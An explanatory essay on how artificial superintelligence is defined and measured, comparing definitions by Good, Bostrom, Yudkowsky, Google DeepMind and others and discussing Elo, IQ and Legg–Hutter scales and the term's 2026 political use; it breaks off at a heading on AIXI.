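# Artificial superintelligence: its definitions, and whether comparisons with human experts or faster thinking can describe it

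## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine mind that far outperforms humans across nearly all kinds of thinking. Nobody has yet built one that everyone would accept, so people describe it by comparison. They call it smarter than the best human minds, or liken it to a nation of experts or to a person who thinks thousands of times faster than others. The accelerated-experts thought experiment combines the last two comparisons into a group of many expert-level minds that cooperate closely and run much faster than people do. The question is whether such a group would describe a machine far more capable than any person.

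Some people think superintelligence can be fully described as many human experts thinking fast, because a large enough team of able people could, given enough time, work out anything a better mind could. Others think this description understates the gap between superintelligence and humans, because a better mind might have ideas that no number of lesser minds would reach at any speed. The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Still others object that the description overstates what a superintelligence could achieve, because even a million fast experts would have to wait for cells to grow in a dish, for builders to finish a factory and for other people to agree to the plan.

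The complaint about overstatement concerns results in the world, so it is compatible with either view of the machine's ability. Someone could think that a superintelligence would have thoughts no human team could have, and also that those thoughts would change the world less than enthusiasts expect. People who find the picture adequate and people who find it too modest disagree about whether more time and more thinkers can substitute for ability.

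### Intelligence, and what it leaves out

Intelligence here means success at many different tasks through thinking. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a formal version of this idea as a guide, defining intelligence as an agent's average performance across all the tasks that a computer could in principle pose. Such definitions depend only on what a system gets done, so they apply equally to a person, a program or a committee. They leave out several things that people often associate with being clever.

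In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Bostrom defined superintelligence without specifying whether it would be conscious and have experiences, or what it would be made of. His definition allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

Knowledge is different from intelligence. An encyclopedia contains more facts than any person knows, but it cannot solve problems. Knowledge does increase what a given mind can do, however, which complicates comparisons with people. A physics student today can answer questions that Newton's contemporaries could not, but few would conclude that the student is more intelligent than Newton. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology and textbooks make people more capable, so the human standard changes over time.

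Power, the ability to bring about what one wants, requires money, tools, allies and legal permission as well as intelligence. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system far more intelligent than humans would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any thinker. Treating intelligence and power as the same thing rules out in advance the possibility that comparing a superintelligence to human experts overstates what it could do.

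### Human-level, superhuman, narrow and general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. The exact level varies by definition. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Time reported in January 2025. This definition requires higher performance over a smaller range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above AGI in capability, but definitions differ on how far above and on which humans to compare it with.

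Both terms require general ability, meaning competence across many unrelated kinds of task. Narrow ability is skill in a single domain, and machines have had superhuman narrow abilities for decades. Chess programs beat every human player, AlphaGo did the same at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold from superintelligence, however good they are, because each can do only one kind of task.

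A general system may surpass every human at one task and fall behind an ordinary person at the next, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), leading models in late 2026 have become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of those problems. Leading models can also finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to tests by the nonprofit METR reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed for them, and people scored philosophical arguments better than models did, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon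 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Serial and parallel thinking

"Many" and "fast" sound like two ways of saying "more". They help with different kinds of work.

In serial thinking, each step needs the result of the one before, as when line forty of a proof depends on line thirty-nine. Extra people do little to shorten it. Parallel thinking can be split into pieces that different workers handle at the same time. Bostrom's example is breaking a code by trying every possible key. A hundred thousand volunteers can each lend a computer to search a share of the keys, without needing to talk to one another.

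Most real work has some parts that can be divided among people and some that can't. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's later book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Speed helps with all of a thinking task, while extra people help only with the parts that can be divided. But a group can also bring varied knowledge and approaches that a single thinker, however fast, may lack.

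Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital minds that more computing power can make a sequence of steps run faster or let more steps run at once. They expect diminishing returns, but still regard this as a major advantage over brains, which nobody can make faster or more parallel in the same way.

### Brain emulation

The clearest way to picture a faster mind is brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Someone would record the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to write software that reproduces how its cells affect one another, then run it. If the copy were faithful, it would think as the original person does.

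Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each neuron has about 5,000 connections, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. Multiplying these gives around 10^17 operations a second, which he thought might be much too high but could not be far too low. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier reached 10^14 by estimating the computing needed to match the human retina, whose function engineers partly know how to reproduce, and scaling that up to the whole brain. The thousandfold difference suggests how uncertain these estimates are, and neither addresses how to write the software.

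Emulation is useful for the question about experts, even as a thought experiment, because it holds everything except speed fixed. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, considered a copied human running a thousand times faster than a biological brain. The copy would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period, and the outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor, but the thoughts would still be of the kind the original person could have had. If the original were an expert, many such copies would literally be an accelerated team of experts.

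### Copies and tokens

Like brain emulations, today's AI models are software. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers that determine how it responds to its input. A company can load this file onto as many machines as it can afford and run the copies at the same time, each working on its own task with the full ability of the original. Human expertise can't be copied this way, so a second surgeon needs about as many years of training as the first.

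Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system's memory can be copied along with its code, so a new copy starts with all the experience of the original. They allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of such copies acting in parallel, which makes it harder to distinguish one mind from a team.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows about 2.5 times, and improved algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. At that rate, for every copy that can run today, ten billion could run in ten years, which is more than the number of people alive. This is an extrapolation, and they say it might fail, for example because investment growth may slow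 or because more advanced models may each need far more computing.

A language model usually produces its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on those before it, so the reasoning of a single copy is largely serial, while a thousand copies can work on separate problems in parallel. Token counts give a rough idea of how much thinking a model has done, much as hours do for a person. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average and, even more roughly, cost $100 to $1,000. One million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

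### Elo ratings

Games offer some of the clearest evidence on how far time and numbers can make up for ability, because every game ends in a result that nobody disputes. Chess players and many AI researchers measure playing strength with the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the formula predicts the stronger player's average result:

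expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points and the weaker about 9, a ratio of ten to one. Each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. A rating of 2,000 therefore has meaning only relative to other players in the same pool, and a chess rating does not measure skill at Go. Within one game, however, the formula puts different kinds of advantage into the same units. If a weak player is rated 600 points below a stronger opponent, and extra thinking time adds 200 points, the extra time has closed a third of the gap.

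### History of the idea

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work, and reasoned that because this work includes designing machines, it would design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he expected computers to gain perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in the rate of their basic signals, but still thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel". In 1993 Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he distinguished minds that are merely faster from minds that are better. Bostrom argued in 1998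 that superhuman AI would probably come within the first third of the new century, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he distinguished fast, collective and qualitatively superior forms of it. AI companies later used the philosophers' term for something they meant to build. By January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing that the company had begun to turn its attention to superintelligence, as Time reported. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be.

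## Definitions of superintelligence and whom each compares the machine with

Every definition of superintelligence has to specify a comparison class (the people the machine is measured against), a breadth (the range of tasks at which it must do better than they do) and a margin (how much better it must do). The comparison class may be one gifted person, a large group of experts, or all of humanity. A limit on how capable a machine may become relative to people has no content until all three are specified. Two people can agree that superintelligence means "smarter than humans" and still be thinking of very different machines, because they assume different comparison classes, breadths or margins.

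### The main definitions

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the word "all", because a machine that excelled at everything except designing machines would not build a better successor.

In 1998 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" across almost all fields, and he listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. Without that list, readers might think he meant something like skill at logic puzzles. In his 2014 book he defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. In this version, probably the most quoted definition, he no longer specifies which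 humans.

In 2024 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scale with five levels of performance. A system had to match half of skilled adults to be rated "Competent", 90% to be rated "Expert" and 99% to be rated "Virtuoso". At the top level, "Superhuman", it had to outperform every human. The scale separately classified systems as narrow or general, and only a general system at the top level counted as ASI. It required no minimum margin over the best human.

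In *Superintelligent* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a machine "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it beats all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except where humans can already perform perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it need only play optimally, because correct play on both sides always ends in a draw. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept this exception in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a result), at least where there is room to improve substantially on human performance.

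In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Earlier that year the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the same institute, had given a stricter definition. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he required that the machine far surpass people in all domains and outperform "collective human expertise".

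| Definition | Comparison class | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Morris and colleagues, 2024 ("Superhuman" level) | Every individual human | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | None |
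| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal play |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering with room for improvement | Much more capable |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far surpassing" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
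| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less |

The definitions differ less on the range of tasks they cover than on whom they compare the machine with, which some leave unclear. "All humans" can mean each human separately or humanity working together. A machine that outperforms each of eight billion people individually might still do worse than a good university department working together. The October 2025 statement allows both readings. Someone could sign it without choosing between them, but an official enforcing the prohibition would need to know which one applies.

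Most definitions use only an adverb to say how far the machine must surpass humans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead requires the machine's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but without a unit of smartness, nobody can say how this differs from a hundred times smarter.

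Breadth may also matter less than the definitions imply. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who were ahead of the people they conquered in technology and planning rather than intelligence. The conquistadors also had local allies and carried diseases to which those people had no immunity, which weakens the example. But a machine could certainly change the world without meeting any definition in the table. Yudkowsky expects most problems in controlling advanced AI to first appear before AI reaches full superintelligence.

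### The Google DeepMind threshold

Genewein and colleagues loosely describe ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Morris and colleagues had earlier compared the machine with individuals. Genewein and colleagues use groups partly to avoid having to decide whether millions of copies of a program are one mind or many, since the answer hardly matters when the machine is compared with a group.

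The definition compares the machine with the best result that a large, well-coordinated group of people, recruited from the whole human population, could achieve. If the best result would come from one brilliant person working alone, that result is the standard. Committees often do worse than their best member, so without this rule a machine could get credit for novel-writing by beating a novel that ten thousand people wrote together.

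They then make the threshold more concrete with the example of tens of thousands of people at expert level working on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. This group is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform groups like this one and take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

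Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years, and ninety thousand would put in 900,000. At forty years per career, that is 5,000 to 22,500 whole careers spent on one problem. The machine would have at most a year. At 48 working weeks a year, the smaller group would work for nearly ten million weeks in total, while today's leading models manage tasks of about one week. However, a company may run many copies of a model at once, which the threshold allows for.

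Person-years can mislead because people and time are not interchangeable. Two hundred thousand experts working for one year have as many person-years as twenty thousand working for ten, but the larger group would probably make less progress on a problem where each discovery depends on the one before. The ten years therefore make the human group stronger than its total person-years suggest.

Nobody could run this contest, so judging a machine by it means guessing what the imaginary group would have done. For old problems, the record of past attempts is a rough substitute. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 when Claude models helped to prove it. Far fewer than twenty thousand mathematicians had worked on it at any time, and they had not coordinated closely, so their failure does not establish that the imaginary group would have failed too. A person also worked on the proof with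 the models. Still, the result makes it plausible that AI is near the threshold in parts of mathematics. The definition requires AI to meet that threshold across virtually all human activity, and current models fall well short of that.

### Why the technology stops at 2010

Genewein and colleagues fix a date because better tools would otherwise keep raising the human standard. If the people in the comparison could use anything they invented, they could also invent an ASI and give it the task, so no machine could ever outperform humanity.

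They judge that a group starting from 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. Actual progress by 2020 supports them. The AI field had reached GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple arithmetic. A better coordinated group might have gone faster, but it would still have been far from the goal.

A drawback of fixing the date is that a machine could outperform the experts of 2010 and still lose to the experts of 2026, who have AI models to help them. Meeting this definition of ASI therefore does not imply that a machine outperforms people with modern tools, or that those people would have nothing to contribute.

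The study considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. A system that scored 90 out of 100 on some broad test alone, and 96 with human help, would not qualify, even if no human group could score above 40 without it.

Genewein and colleagues reject this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because people might go on improving a machine's work long after it had overtaken them. Second, they think it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. Renaming the definition would resolve the second objection. The first is stronger, because a machine that far surpassed every human institution could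 still fail the test if people could offer a few useful suggestions.

### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence should almost never make errors that people could foresee. He calls this property epistemic efficiency, meaning that no human or human group can predict the direction in which the system's estimates are wrong. A machine might outperform people at nearly everything and still lack this property.

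A superintelligence's estimates may be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, even a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. But a person would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too low just because hydrogen atoms are so light, since the machine would already have taken that into account. To improve on the estimate, the person would need a fact or a line of reasoning that the machine had missed.

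The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let *X* be the true number and *M* the machine's estimate. Let *H* be everything a person knows, including *M*. The machine is efficient relative to that person if

E[*X* | *H*] = *M*

The left-hand side is the value the person should expect given everything they know. The equation means that once they have seen the machine's answer, they can do no better on average than to adopt it.

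Yudkowsky compares this with share prices. An investor without private information cannot predict that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20% over the next six months. If public evidence pointed clearly to such a rise, other investors would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. Prices often turn out to have been too high or too low, but an ordinary investor could rarely have told which in advance.

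The comparison also suggests why efficiency is not a complete definition of superintelligence. A stock market is roughly efficient relative to most investors, but it does little except set prices, so nobody calls it a superintelligence. A machine could also be efficient without surpassing anyone, if it knew what the best-informed people know and reasoned exactly as well as they do.

Researchers could run this test, unlike the contest with the experts of 2010. They could collect a thousand of a machine's estimates and let specialists bet on which are too high and which too low. If the specialists consistently made money, the machine would not be efficient in that field. The test works only for quantities whose true values eventually become known, which excludes many of the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer.

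Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to actions and calls it instrumental efficiency. Let *U* measure how far the machine achieves its goals. If a person can see that plan B would serve those goals better than plan A, so that E[*U* | A] < E[*U* | B], then a prediction that the machine will follow A is probably wrong. The machine may not choose B either, since there may be a still better plan that nobody has thought of. This reasoning casts doubt on any story in which a superintelligence loses because it overlooks something obvious to the storyteller.

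### Hard cases

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person, and it would outperform tens of thousands of well-organised clerks, but it is too narrow to meet any of the definitions of superintelligence. AlphaFold is also too narrow. Keep the Future Human lists it with chess programs as narrow AI. Morris and colleagues place it at their highest level of performance but class it as narrow.

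A system that equals the best experts in every field, but does not surpass them, is harder to classify. It fails the definitions of Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because it is no better than the best expert in any given field. But it has a wider range of expertise than any human has ever had. It would tie with a leading virologist at virology and beat that same person at law, chess and tax accounting. Most people who met it would probably call it superintelligent.

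Genewein and colleagues accept that this system would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Keep the Future Human calls it "full" AGI and compares its intelligence to the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts. So writers who agree about what a machine can do may still disagree about whether to call it an AGI or a superintelligence.

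The case may also be less stable than it sounds, because many tasks need more than one kind of expertise. Drafting a law on engineered viruses, for example, requires knowledge of both legislation and virology. The machine would presumably do this better than any lawyer or virologist working alone, so it would exceed every individual at a great many mixed tasks. But it might not exceed a lawyer and a virologist who worked well together, so whether it surpasses humans at these tasks depends on whether it is compared with a person or a team.

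A large company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do, but in 1998 Bostrom denied that companies, or even the whole scientific community, were superintelligences. He argued that they are not intellects, and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That example concerns breadth of ability. The separate requirement that a superintelligence be an intellect is difficult to apply to a program running as millions of copies. Bostrom's 2014 book did allow for a collective superintelligence, though only one far beyond any existing organisation. Genewein and colleagues count companies among the things an ASI must outperform.

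A definition that compares a machine with people is ambiguous unless it says which tools the people may use. A calculator, for example, does not surpass people at arithmetic if they may use one too. Good's definition, which compares the machine with "any man however clever", is far harder to satisfy if the man has a language model from 2026 than if he has a slide rule. Bostrom also listed "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry" among the possible kinds of superintelligence, so a scientist with a powerful AI chip implanted in their head might count as the superintelligence, while a colleague with the same chip in a laptop would count as a human with a tool. The Google DeepMind threshold is at least clear about the comparison class, whose members may use any laptop that was on sale in 2010.

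### Whether the word needs a stronger form

Around January 2026, some people who write about AI risk thought "superintelligence" had lost its meaning, and they argued online about whether to defend the old sense or find a new word. Those defending the old sense pointed out that hardly anyone had called Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, a superintelligence. They saw no reason to use the word for systems that were better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

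Others thought it was too late to restrict the word "superintelligence", since companies and journalists would keep using it for impressive systems and researchers needed a name for machines only moderately more capable than people. They suggested "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could keep up only by changing themselves just as radically. Part of the appeal of this clumsy phrase was that few other people would want to use it.

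The strongest criticism was that "overwhelming" does not describe intelligence. Whether a machine overwhelms people depends on their defences and how much of their strength they use, so a machine less capable than humanity as a whole might still defeat a divided or inattentive humanity. Some therefore preferred "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger without implying that the machine must be cleverer than everyone together. The criticism seems right, because a term that combines ability with its effects makes it harder to ask whether great ability would have great effects. As for ability itself, the proposal compares the machine with a larger group and requires a larger margin, and a definition can state both without a new adjective.

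### "Super Intelligence" as a government term

The word's meaning then widened much further in official American use. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that United States documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" instead. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) noted that the word already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant it in that sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that he had signed an executive order making the change.

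Trump's order to US agencies defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Giella reports that this means a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives set by people. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch. It exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

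This definition does not require a system to outperform anyone by any margin, and performing one task is enough to meet it. A spam filter and a program that suggests films both qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether that definition should replace the one in the statute.

Federal agencies now use both terms, sometimes on the same web page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence". That would restore a comparison with people, although Lieu did not say which people.

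The confusion could have legal consequences. The review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* explains that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intend. Precise thresholds can also cause problems, because they go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers exceeded it.

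In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the executive order's definition would cover software that most Americans use every day, while one that used Google DeepMind's would cover no system released so far.

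## Whether intelligence has a scale on which a gap can be measured

Replacing "much smarter" with a number requires a scale of intelligence. Many familiar scales only rank things and don't measure how far apart they are. A claim that a machine will be a thousand times smarter than people needs a scale that does more than rank.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by the comparisons that make sense on them. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much.

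On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero point is set by convention. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 15°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale has a true zero, which means none of the quantity being measured. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

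Speed and headcount both have ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that one value is a thousand times another. A copied brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original is that much faster whether time is measured in seconds or years, and a million copies are a thousand times as many as a thousand copies. "A thousand times smarter" has no such meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence and defines its zero. This probably helps explain why people who want to convey a huge gap so often talk about speed and numbers. How much ability a thousandfold increase in speed would add is a separate question.

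### What an IQ score measures

IQ looks like a ready-made scale of intelligence. Testers give people tasks such as completing patterns, defining words and repeating strings of digits, and compare each person's results with those of a large sample of people the same age. They then assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of the sample.

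An IQ score is a rank expressed in points. Testers assign the scores to fit a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 145. An IQ of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

IQ is still useful for comparing people, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it does not measure expertise in a trade, persistence or good judgement. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter suggest that this definition is less facetious than it sounds.

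IQ works much less well for machines than for people. An IQ of 190 corresponds to about one person in a billion. An IQ of 250 would correspond to about one in 10^23, far more people than have ever lived, so testers could not find anyone to calibrate such a score against. Abilities also may not go together in a machine as they do in people, so a high score may predict little about what else the machine can do.

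### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) avoids some of these problems by requiring an ASI to lead the best humans by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because this rule compares two differences, it needs only an interval scale, which doesn't require a definition of zero intelligence. But the choice of scale can still change the answer enormously.

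Suppose that people in some field have ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. The median professional is at 1,500 and the best human at 2,500. The best human leads by 1,000 points, so an ASI must lead the best human by 2,000:

2,500 + 2 × (2,500 − 1,500) = 4,500

Now convert each rating *R* into a strength of 10^(*R*/400). On this scale, a player three times as strong as an opponent can expect to win three points for every one the opponent wins. The median professional has a strength of about 5,600 and the best human about 1,778,000. Applying the same rule to strengths gives:

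1,778,000 + 2 × (1,778,000 − 5,600) ≈ 5,323,000

A machine with a strength of 5,323,000 has a rating of about 2,690 and would take about three-quarters of the points in a match against the best human. A machine rated 4,500 would lose about one point in every 100,000 games against the same opponent. Yet each machine has exactly the required lead on one of the scales, and both scales predict the same results for every game.

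The headline definition leaves this choice open, but in the notes to the model, the forecasters measure ability in standard deviations above the median. To place an AI on this scale, they imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the human population, as if from parallel Earths. They work out what percentage of those people the AI would outperform, then use a bell curve to convert that percentage into standard deviations. An ASI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the ratings in the example followed a bell curve, this method would give the higher threshold of 4,500.

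The threshold also depends on the size of the group that the best human comes from. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts the threshold at 9.3. The best of a million is about 4.8 above, which puts it at 14.3. The AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for each job, so that the requirement doesn't vary with the size and quality of the profession. The ASI must reach the required level in 95% of American jobs that people can do remotely, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

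More seriously, the scale relies on people who do not exist. A threshold of 9.3 standard deviations corresponds to about one person in 10^20, and nobody knows whether human ability follows a bell curve that far out. Human ability may well have a ceiling. No person on any number of parallel Earths could multiply as fast as a pocket calculator, so the calculator outperforms 100% of people and is infinitely many standard deviations above the median. A supercomputer gets the same score. Where human ability has a ceiling, the scale cannot distinguish a machine just above that ceiling from one far above it.

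The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises its forecasts for ASI and changes how its website displays progress, but doesn't offer a new definition. The website used to show "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in software. It now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One reason for the change is that effective compute already depends on a measure of capability. To say that new software is twice as efficient, researchers have to show that it reaches the same capability with half the computing power, so they need a way to tell when capability is the same.

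The index also shows how much the impression of progress depends on the choice of scale. It stood at 161 at the time of the update, and the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. Another 15 points would be a 9% rise in the index and, if the pattern held, would come with a 900% rise in revenue. The 9% means nothing, because the index has no true zero. Revenue has a true zero, but it measures what customers will pay, which depends on much besides intelligence.

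### The Legg–Hutter score

A scale based on human results is limited by human ability. Legg and Hutter proposed one that does not refer to people. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess game, a maze or a stock market. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1.

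The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

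There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and agents that guess the same way score higher under this weighting.

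A toy world with three environments and two agents shows how the sum works. One agent is a flexible learner that picks up simple patterns but plays poor chess, and the other is a superb chess program that can do almost nothing else.

| Environment | Complexity *K* | Weight 2^(−*K*) | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the same button every time | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
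| Alternate between two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675, while the chess program scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. In reality, describing chess takes far more than three bits, so the weight given to chess would be tiny.

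The paper *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the formula for giving so much weight to the simplest problems. An environment that takes 50 more bits to describe counts for about a million billion times less. Simple environments are not always easy, though. Go, for example, has short rules but is very hard to play well.

The score is a single number that applies equally to a person, an animal or a program, but "a thousand times smarter" does not make sense on this scale. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so one agent could be a thousand times as intelligent as another only if the other scored below 0.001. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions a natural choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of 0.5. With those weights, even a perfect agent could not be twice as intelligent as a random one. The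 AI Futures rule can also fail here. If the median professional scored 0.6 and the best human 0.75, an ASI would have to score 1.05, which is above the maximum.

### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

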